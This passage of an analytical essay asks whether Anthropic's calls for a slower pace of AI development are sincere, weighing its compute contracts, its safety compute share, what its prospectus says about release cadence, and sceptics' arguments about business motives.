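That answer fits the ten-year contract Anthropic signed with Amazon in April. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic enlarged its SpaceX deal, its easiest contract to cancel, which it will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice. A shortage of capacity for customers can explain that decision, and Anthropic had such a shortage at the time.

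Amodei asked labs to slow the improvement of their models. A lab could do that while buying more compute if it used the extra chips to serve customers or do safety research. Spending figures are therefore a poor test of whether he meant it. The share of compute used to make models more capable would be a much better test.

Anthropic has published a little about how it divides its compute. In a sample week in July, 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If Anthropic doubled that to 12%, the share left for other R&D would fall from 94% to 88%, a cut of about 6%. It could do this without breaking a contract or getting a rival's agreement. The change would hardly slow the company down, but a rising safety share in later figures would be some evidence that its priorities had changed.

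### What Anthropic tells investors about pacing

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus is a useful check on an executive's essay. But its warnings can cover events that management doesn't expect.

Zvi interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This matches the essay, in which only the first step was one a company could take alone. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic also warns its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

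The draft that Reuters saw in September is harder to reconcile with a slower pace. In it, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The company first submitted a draft in June, so that wording may be older than the essay.

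Anthropic's sales suggest the claim about new models is true. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, some customers would leave for newer models from OpenAI or Google. It would lose less than 80% of its revenue, though, because many customers would keep using the models they had.

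### Insincere, or unable to stop alone

Sceptics think the calls for a slower pace serve the labs' business interests. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was about to list its shares when Amodei wrote his essay, and warnings about how powerful a product is can also serve as advertising. A joint slowdown would also let each lab earn money from a model for longer before replacing it, so a company in Game A would welcome a limit that also bound its rivals.

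David Sacks made a related argument in June, that the regulation Anthropic supports would protect established labs from newcomers. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* accepts that regulation often helps incumbents but argues that Anthropic is sincere, because its founders worried about AI long before that concern was profitable. This stance also helps Anthropic hire researchers. A policy can be both sincere and profitable, so showing that Anthropic would gain from a slowdown doesn't show that it is pretending.

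Choices that cost the company money would be better evidence of sincerity. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the delay had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He also cited biological safeguards so strict that they annoy biologists, and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Zvi agrees that such choices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic was also short of compute, so it might not have been able to serve everyone who wanted Mythos.

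Anthropic has said that it won't fall behind alone. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The same month, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

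Kaplan's explanation comes closer to the definition of a race than anything the executives said about capex. He described a company that would, under some conditions, hold back if its rivals did, but is going ahead because they aren't holding back. However, he was talking about developing models, and a lab could follow the same policy with a larger or smaller budget.

Another reason Amodei gives for staying at the frontier is his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic puts pressure on other labs to build AI responsibly by showing that it can be done. He says this works far better when the company doing it is a frontier lab. He may well be right, but this makes his motives harder to infer from his spending, because a lab that wanted to set an example and one that only wanted to win would both buy enough compute to keep up.

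Once they have signed, both kinds of lab have the same incentive to use their capacity, because under take-or-pay terms leaving chips idle would save little money. But Anthropic can give up its SpaceX capacity from early 2027. If a binding agreement to slow down then came into force and Anthropic still kept every chip for training, it could no longer attribute that decision to its rivals or its contracts.
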